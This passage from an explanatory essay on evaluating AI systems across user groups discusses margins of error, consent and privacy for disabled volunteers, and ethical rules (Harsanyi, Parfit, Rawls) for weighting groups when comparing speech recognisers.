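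The lack of an increase among real users offers only limited reassurance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that such comparisons have wide margins of error because bad responses are extremely rare and the trials are fairly small. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis and the old model answers 5% of those badly. It would give about 50 bad responses in ten million messages. If the new model gave 40 in the same number of messages, the difference of ten would have a margin of error of about ±19. Detecting a 20% improvement reliably would take roughly 70 million messages for each model. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the August trial to show what size of increase it could have detected.

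Evaluators need both the failure rate in actual use, which shows how many people are affected, and results on hard cases, which show what happens in the conversations where a bad answer might be most dangerous. A decline on the hard cases deserves an explanation even if the failure rate in use looks stable.

Simulated users also let outsiders run these tests. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with stories and role-play about suicide. Simulated users can help find such weaknesses but, like synthetic stutters, they can't show how often real people will encounter them.

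### The choices behind a result

Barocas and colleagues list 11 choices that shape a disaggregated evaluation. The table applies them to a test of dictation software on people with aphasia.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Show that a gap exists, or find its cause |
| Evaluator | The developer, who knows the system, or an outsider, whom users may trust more |
| Timing | Before release or afterwards |
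| System | The whole app, or only the recogniser inside it |
| Place | A laboratory or the user's kitchen |
| Groups | Everyone with aphasia, or each type and severity |
| Other factors | Age, background noise and length of recording |
| Data | An existing archive, online videos, customers' recordings or new volunteers |
| Metrics | Word error rate, invented text or early cut-offs |
| Analysis | Plain averages, or a model that allows for repeated recordings of one person |
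| Transparency | Publish the data and code, or only a summary |

Conclusive evidence about several groups requires enough people from each and a way to account for everything else that affects performance, which usually means collecting new data. For this reason, Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. Keeping a factor constant makes the comparison cleaner but can hide a problem. For instance, if every recording comes from a quiet room, the test can't show whether noise reduces recognition accuracy more for slurred speech than for typical speech.

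Barocas and colleagues cite a warning from NIST that readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%, and they suggest reporting errors instead of successes and comparing groups by ratio. A group with a 10% error rate meets ten times as many errors as a group with a 1% rate, though the rates differ by only nine points. Similarly, when GPT-5.6's self-harm score fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, the rate of bad responses tripled, which is easy to miss when only the scores are reported.

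### When equal performance misleads

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that equal error rates across groups are an unreliable sign of fairness, even with plenty of representative data. They studied models that predict uncertain outcomes, such as whether a patient will fall ill. Some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', and these people may make up a larger share of one group than another.

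Suppose the best possible model is wrong about 5% of straightforward patients and 50% of complicated ones. In group A, 90% of patients are straightforward, so its error rate is 9.5%. In group B, only half are, so its error rate is 27.5%. A model with an error rate of 27.5% for both groups would look fairer, but it would make nearly three times as many mistakes in group A without making fewer in group B.

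Pfohl and colleagues propose comparing similar cases by reweighting the results for the whole population to match group B's mix of patients. If the gap disappears, the difference in mix explains it. In their test on US census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial groups in predictions of income, but less of the gap in predictions of who had public health insurance.

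The method can also make a bad model look acceptable. If a speech recogniser fails on slurred speech from anyone, an evaluator who compares equally slurred recordings would find no gap between people with and without dysarthria. But dysarthria causes slurred speech, and a developer could fix the problem with better training data. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate errors due to a poor model from errors that no model could avoid.

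Their argument also applies less directly to speech and photographs, where there is usually a correct answer. If a listener can understand every word a person says, a speech recogniser could in principle do so too, and equal performance is a sensible goal. Where listeners can't make out the words, the listeners' error rate would be a fairer standard than zero.

Selection bias can invalidate either comparison. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many disabled people couldn't record or upload the samples that researchers needed. Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 20% for the four-fifths of a group who manage to upload a recording and 90% for the rest. The published error rate will be 20%, although the true average for the group is 34%. The evaluator can't detect this from the uploaded recordings, so they have to find out who dropped out and why.

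### Consent and privacy

Finding 321 people with aphasia by random screening would mean asking tens of thousands of people about their health. Recruiting through clinics and support groups avoids most of that intrusion, but the evaluator still has a list of people and their diagnoses, which an employer or insurer could misuse. A recording of a person's voice may also identify them, even without a name.

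Barocas and colleagues point out that some people may not want an evaluation, whatever its benefits, because a dataset that records their group can harm them. They recommend asking people about their group membership where possible, since guessing it can be inaccurate and insulting. A researcher who labelled strangers in online videos as having dysarthria would risk mislabelling and insulting them. Researchers who scrape data can also rarely ask for consent or pay the people in it. An Illinois law on biometric data has led to many lawsuits over how companies collect and use such data.

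Collecting data directly is usually the best approach despite its cost, because new volunteers can agree to specific uses and be paid. The consent process and the recording app both have to be accessible. A long form is a poor way to get informed consent from someone whose aphasia makes reading difficult, and some volunteers can't hold a phone steady. Even then, testing places an extra burden on people the system already serves badly. The burden is greatest for small groups, because every developer needs the same few volunteers. A shared test set would reduce it, though developers could end up training on that set.

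To estimate how many users show signs of psychosis, a company has to classify real conversations with people who came to talk, not to take part in a study. There is a strong safety reason to do this, but the company should use the labels only for the evaluation, not for purposes such as advertising, and delete them once they are no longer needed.

Publishing detailed results can also expose people. A report might give the error rate for women under 40 with global aphasia in one city when the sample includes only one such woman. Sharing averages instead of recordings, as SureMap allows, doesn't protect her, because the average for a group of one is her own result. The evaluator can publish results for broader categories and give the detailed figures only to researchers who agree to keep them confidential. The evaluator should still state how many people they tested in each broad category,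 so that readers can tell which groups they tested and which they left out.

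## How to weight groups in a final score

Even with reliable error rates for every group, a buyer still needs a way to weight the groups to decide which of two systems is better. The voice assistant described earlier, System A, errs on 4% of requests from 99% of its users and on 30% from the other 1%, who have slurred speech and limited use of their hands. System B errs on 5% and 10%, respectively. If everyone makes the same number of requests, weighting each group by its share of users gives an overall error rate of 4.26% for A and 5.05% for B, so A looks better.

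Out of every 10,000 requests, 9,900 come from the large group and 100 from the small one. Switching from A to B causes 99 more failures in the large group and 20 fewer in the small one. B therefore does less harm overall if a failure costs someone in the small group more than 99/20, or 4.95, times as much as it costs anyone else. The general formula is

break-even cost ratio = (large group's share × rise in its error rate) / (small group's share × fall in its error rate)

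The ratio rises quickly as the small group shrinks. If only 0.1% of users had slurred speech, a failure would have to harm them about 50 times as much as other users for B to win. If 5% did, B would win even if every failure did the same harm.

### The same two systems under six rules

The table scores both systems in six ways. The cost-weighted average treats a failure as ten times as harmful to the small group. The average over the worst-served users treats everyone within a group as having the same error rate. The floor requires a system to handle at least 85% of the requests from every listed group.

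| Rule | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-weighted average | 4.26% | 5.05% | A |
| Cost-weighted average | 6.96 | 5.95 | B |
| Equal weight per group | 17% | 7.5% | B |
| Worst-group error | 30% | 10% | B |
| Average over the worst-served 5% of users | 9.2% | 6.0% | B |
| Floor of 85% | Fails | Passes | B |

B wins five times out of six, partly because of the numbers chosen for the table. A would win if the cost ratio were four or if the score were the average over the worst-served quarter of users, and both systems would pass if the floor were 65%.

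The share-weighted average doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. The cost-weighted average multiplies each group's share by its error rate and by the harm of one failure, so the result is no longer a percentage. A's score of 6.96 means that 100 requests do as much harm as about seven failures in the large group. This score doesn't reflect how failures are spread within a group. If A failed on every request from three in ten users in the small group and on none from the rest, it would still score 6.96, even though the product would be useless to those three in ten.

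Equal weighting gives each group the same share of the final score, regardless of size. If one group contains 1% of users and the other 99%, each person in the smaller group counts 99 times as much as each person in the larger one, whether or not failures harm them more.

Worst-group error measures only the error rate of the worst group. A System C that errs on 9.9% of requests from every group would beat B by a tenth of a percentage point on this measure. Over 10,000 requests, C would average 0.1 fewer failures than B for the small group and 485 more for the large group.

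An evaluator can average over the worst-served users by ranking people by error rate, without defining any groups. The worst 5% is the whole small group, which is 1% of all users, plus another 4% of all users from the large group, so A scores (1 × 30% + 4 × 4%) / 5 = 9.2%. This rule also ignores the cost of a failure, and it needs many requests from each person. If a system failed everyone exactly 4% of the time and the evaluator tested ten requests per person, the unluckiest 5% would appear to have an error rate of about 21%.

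In January 2026, Gans proposed publishing tail measures of this kind, such as the result for the worst cluster of tasks, alongside the mean when rare, serious failures determine whether people adopt a system. Because his clusters group tasks rather than people, a benchmark could follow his advice and still test only one kind of speaker. But the idea is easy to apply to users. A report on System A could give its error rate as 4.26% on average and 9.2% for the worst-served 5% of users.

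A floor doesn't distinguish between scores on the same side of it. If a team raised A's success rate for the small group from 70% to 84%, A would still fail. A floor also doesn't rank two systems that both pass, so the evaluator needs another rule to choose between them.

### When a failure does more harm

There are two quite different reasons to give the small group extra weight. One is that a failure does more harm to these users. The argument goes like this:

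1. An error matters because of what it does to the person affected.
2. The same error does more harm to someone who depends on the system, is less likely to notice the mistake or has fewer ways to put it right.
3. Equal harms count equally, whoever suffers them.
4. So each error should count in proportion to the harm it does.

The cost-weighted average gives everyone's interests equal weight, so it doesn't favour disabled people as such. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) defended equal weight by imagining a person who chooses between two societies, knowing they have an equal chance of being anyone in the one they choose. That person would choose the society with the higher average wellbeing. Someone choosing between A and B in this way would have a 1% chance of having slurred speech, and would pick B if a failure was more than 4.95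 times as bad for people with slurred speech as for everyone else. Harsanyi's argument therefore leads to the cost-weighted average.

A share-weighted average assumes that every failure does the same amount of harm, so a developer who uses one is already estimating harm. The developer might still object that any explicit figure is arbitrary. Harsanyi faced the same complaint about comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. He conceded that such comparisons are often wrong, but argued that nobody can avoid them, since people make them whenever they decide which friend most needs their time. Informed observers also agree on these comparisons fairly often.

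Choosing a system also commits the buyer to an estimate of the cost ratio. Harsanyi gives the example of someone offered either $100 if a candidate wins or $100 if he loses. Their choice shows whether they think he is more likely to win or lose. Similarly, a buyer who wants to do the least harm and picks A is betting that the cost ratio is below 4.95.

The evaluator therefore only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below five. Suppose most users lose ten seconds when a request fails, because they repeat it or get up and press the switch. Someone in the small group loses 20 seconds if repeating it works, and ten minutes if it doesn't and they have to wait for a carer. If they have to wait after one failure in ten, the average loss is 78 seconds and the ratio is 7.8, so B is better. A is better only if they have to wait after fewer than about one failure in 20, which a diary study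 could check. Lost time is not the only harm, since a failed call for help after a fall could outweigh years of lost minutes.

The ratio depends on how a model is used, so the same model may need different ratios for different uses. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) give the example of face recognition in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. When police scan a crowd for wanted people, a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest. When the authorities use it to monitor visa compliance, a missed match can lead to deportation.

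### When equal harm counts for more

The other reason for extra weight is that a harm of the same size may matter more when it falls on someone whose life is already going worse. This argument has different premises:

1. Some people are worse off than others in ways that matter morally.
2. A benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the person who receives it.
3. People in the small group are worse off than other users.
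4. So sparing them a harm matters more than sparing someone else an equal harm.

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) uses the name "Priority View" for the idea that benefits to worse-off people matter more. He introduces it with an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the suburbs would help the healthy child substantially more than moving to a city would help the disabled child. Nagel thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, though other considerations could outweigh this.

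On the Priority View, it doesn't matter whether anyone else is better off. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them.

The priority view doesn't set how much extra weight to give benefits to worse-off people, and Parfit says people have to use their judgement. The view is also disputed. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy defends the principle that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but argues that the view itself fails.

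The weakest premise for an evaluator is that people in the small group are worse off. Parfit compares a disabled woman who needs a wheelchair with a less fortunate person who isn't disabled. Her need may be more urgent, but her other advantages may make her life better overall. A diagnosis therefore doesn't show that someone is badly off, and many disabled people would reasonably object to a score that assumed it did. The argument from greater harm doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is the safer basis for a score.

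### Counting the same thing twice

An evaluator who accepts both arguments can multiply the two weights:

weight of a failure = harm it does × priority of the person harmed

A final score can count both how much a failure harms a group and how badly off that group already is, as long as the two numbers measure different things. In Parfit's example, an extra $100 usually does a poor person more good than a rich one, and on the Priority View each unit of that good also matters more because the poor person is worse off.

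An evaluator counts moral concern twice if it also raises her estimate of harm. Suppose a failure does three times as much harm to people in the small group, and she gives them a priority weight of 1.5. The combined weight is 4.5, so A narrowly wins. But if she gets the harm estimate from a panel that has already raised it from 3 to 4.5 out of sympathy, multiplying by 1.5 gives 6.75, and B wins. She can reduce this risk by asking the panel for facts, such as the minutes lost or how often somebody else had to step in.

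An evaluator can count the same factor twice by giving users a higher priority weight because they have no alternative, when their dependence has already raised the harm estimate. Survey figures on how many people an AI tool has harmed carry a similar risk, since they already partly reflect how often people use it. If the error metric counts severe mistakes more heavily, the cost ratio must leave severity out.

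### Maximin and the case for floors

The philosopher John Rawls gave the worst-off a much stronger claim. He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought this rational under three conditions:

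1. The people choosing have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gaining more than the maximin choice guarantees them.
3. The other options have outcomes they could not accept.

Rawls later said that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor part in the argument for maximin. This matters because anyone choosing between A and B knows that 1% of users are in the small group. The other conditions for using maximin can still hold. B fails the large group one more time per 100 requests, which most people would hardly notice. A 30% failure rate is tolerable for playing songs but not for calling for help. Maximin therefore gives a good reason to prefer B to A when the assistant handles emergencies.

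It gives no reason to prefer System C to B. If an error rate of 9.9% is acceptable, 10% is hardly intolerable, and choosing C would make the large group much worse off. Rawls's conditions therefore support floors better than they support worst-group error. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about Rawls's own theory, that maximin stops being a rational way to choose if every option guarantees basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum.

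Harsanyi objected that maximin gives the worst-off absolute priority, however little they stand to gain. He imagined a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other with terminal cancer. Under maximin, the doctor would have to give the drug to the patient with cancer, who would gain only a few months.

Rawls replied that he meant the principle for large institutions, not for a doctor's decisions, which suggests that he wouldn't have used it to choose a voice assistant. Harsanyi answered that scale makes no difference, since a country allocating scarce medical staff faces the same choice as the doctor. He seems right. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness is separate from maximin as a rule for choices under uncertainty, so a person could reject the argument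 about choice and still accept the standard.

Worst-group error picks out the group with the highest error rate, which may not be the worst-off people, the group Rawls had in mind. For example, a group of students amusing themselves with tongue-twisters could easily have the highest error rate.

### When the worst group is only the noisiest

Small samples exaggerate worst-group error. Suppose 20 groups all have a true error rate of 10%, and the evaluator tests 50 people from each, with one request per person. On average, the highest measured error rate will be about 18.5%. A developer who tests more groups will therefore tend to get a worse score, which gives developers a reason to test fewer. The evaluator can correct for this by testing new people from the group with the highest measured error rate and publishing their result.

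Testing more people won't help if the reference answers are wrong. If human transcribers mishear 8% of requests from people with slurred speech, a perfect recogniser would appear to fail on about 8% of them. The evaluator could instead ask the speakers what they said. Dropping the group would be a mistake, because speech that confuses transcribers probably confuses recognisers too.

Similar problems affect training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced a method called group DRO. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Group DRO minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

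choose the model that minimises the largest average loss in any group

For large neural networks, good training results on the worst group carried over to new examples only with enough regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one group's labels contain far more mistakes than the others', the model either learns the mistakes or never brings that group's loss down to the level of the others. So a developer who trains for a good worst-group score needs to check it on new speakers and with reliable transcripts.

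### Making everyone equally badly off

Some evaluations report the gap in failure rates between groups, which is 26 percentage points for System A and five for System B. On this measure, a System D that failed every group 30% of the time would score best because it would have no gap.

Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" to mean making a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. A developer can reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Once the false alarms become unacceptable, the developer can still close the gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but this helps no Black patients and causes some white patients to miss follow-up care they need.

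Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both narrowed gaps between groups partly by lowering results for the better-served group. This happens because such methods also try to keep overall accuracy high, and changing the least certain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Readers can't tell who gained and who lost from a report that gives only the gap.

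Parfit points out that if inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in one respect, even though it would help no blind person. Many people find that absurd. The Priority View avoids this implication because it is based on how well each person is doing, not on how people compare.

None of the six rules in the table rewards levelling down, but worst-group error and floors don't always penalise it. If B's error rate for the large group rose from 5% to 9%, its worst-group error would still be 10%. The evaluator can fix this by using cost-weighted averages to choose among the systems that pass the floor.

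Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend floors, which they call minimum rate constraints. In a demonstration on census data, a model predicted positive outcomes for women less often than for men. Requiring a minimum rate for both groups raised the women's rate to the men's without lowering the men's. Setting a floor usually reduces overall accuracy more than a standard method that closes the gap by the same amount.

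Moving from A to B makes the large group slightly worse off, but it isn't levelling down if the small group's improvement depends on that loss. The developer should check whether it does. For example, people who stutter benefit when an assistant waits longer before it stops listening, and making the longer wait an optional setting spares everyone else the delay. If a similar setting gave error rates of 4% for the large group and 10% for the small group, the share-weighted average would be 4.06%, and neither A nor B would beat the new version under any of the six rules.

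Floors can do harm if they keep a product off the market. Blocking A would take away an assistant that works 96% of the time for most people and 70% of the time for the small group, who may still be better off with it than with nothing. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that temporarily withholding a model could be justified to force improvements. A deadline for meeting the floor would also put pressure on the developer, but everyone could keep using the product in the meantime.

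### Groups within groups

Evaluators can always divide a group further, for example from people with slurred speech to those with cerebral palsy, and then to women over 60 with severe cerebral palsy. Each division can raise the worst-group error but never lower it. If every request counted as its own group, a system that failed even once would have a worst-group error of 100%.

Equal weighting is easy to manipulate. If A's developer split the large group into 21 regional accents with identical error rates and left the small group whole, A would beat B, with an average error rate of 5.18% against B's 5.23%.

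A cost-weighted average stays the same when a group is divided, as long as each part keeps its own share, cost and error rate. An average over the worst-served users doesn't depend on how groups are divided either. Both methods also fit Harsanyi's and Parfit's arguments better, because those arguments are about individual people. Groups are useful mainly because evaluators can rarely measure each person's error rate precisely.

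Floors need a list of groups, which the evaluator should settle before the test. It makes sense to divide a group if its parts are likely to differ in how often the system fails or how much harm a failure does, and if she can recruit enough people from each part. When testers discover an unexpected problem in a smaller group, they can add that group to the list and test the system with new people from it.

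### Who sets the weights

Canada's accessibility standard directs organisations to prioritise risks for disabled people but doesn't specify by how much, so somebody has to choose the weight. Disabled users know more than developers about how much harm a failure does, but they may have an interest in a high estimate, while developers have an interest in a low one.

Harsanyi described the same tension in politics. He wrote that steelworkers who press for their own interests are biased but know what they are talking about, while a benevolent millionaire who takes up their cause from far away may badly misjudge what they need. He also thought that anyone judging whether it is fair to serve students a lot of fish has to ask whether the students like fish, not whether the judge does. A sighted panel that spends an afternoon imagining being blind may misjudge blind users' needs in much the same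 way as the millionaire.

It is probably best to divide the work. People who use the system can describe what happened after a failure, how long it took to put right and who had to help. Researchers can check some of these accounts, which limits exaggeration. Setting the floor and any priority weight is a moral decision that affects everyone, so it should also involve other users and the public. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise argue that people need to discuss acceptable levels of harm locally and can't settle them by mathematical convenience.

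Whoever chooses the weights should do so before seeing the results. Someone who already knows how A and B performed could choose a cost ratio of 4.5 or 5.5 depending on which product they sell, and either would look reasonable.

### One score, a table or a set of floors

Buyers like a single score because they can compare products quickly, but it hides the weights used, and few readers will look them up. A table of results by group lets readers apply their own weights, though a long table also lets a salesperson quote the most flattering row. Floors, meaning a minimum score for each group, show clearly which groups get an acceptable service, but they encourage developers to aim just above the minimum.

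An evaluator can publish the floor results, the results for each group and a cost-weighted score together, with the floors first. The report on System A would begin by stating that it fails the floor for people with slurred speech. A table would give each group's error rate, the number of people tested and the margin of error. The cost-weighted score could come last, with its weights printed beside it.

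Evaluators should report the break-even ratio on its own line, for example as "A does less harm than B only if a failure harms people with slurred speech less than about five times as much as it harms other users." This is more useful than either system's average because a speech clinic and a company that sells music speakers can use it to see what they disagree about, and each can then choose for itself.

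The ratio also needs a margin of error, and the large group can be the main source of uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator tests each system on 500 people from each group, with one request per person. The one-point difference in the large group would have a margin of error of about ±2.6 points, so the test couldn't show whether those users lose anything by switching to B. If they don't, B is better no matter how the two groups' failures are weighted.
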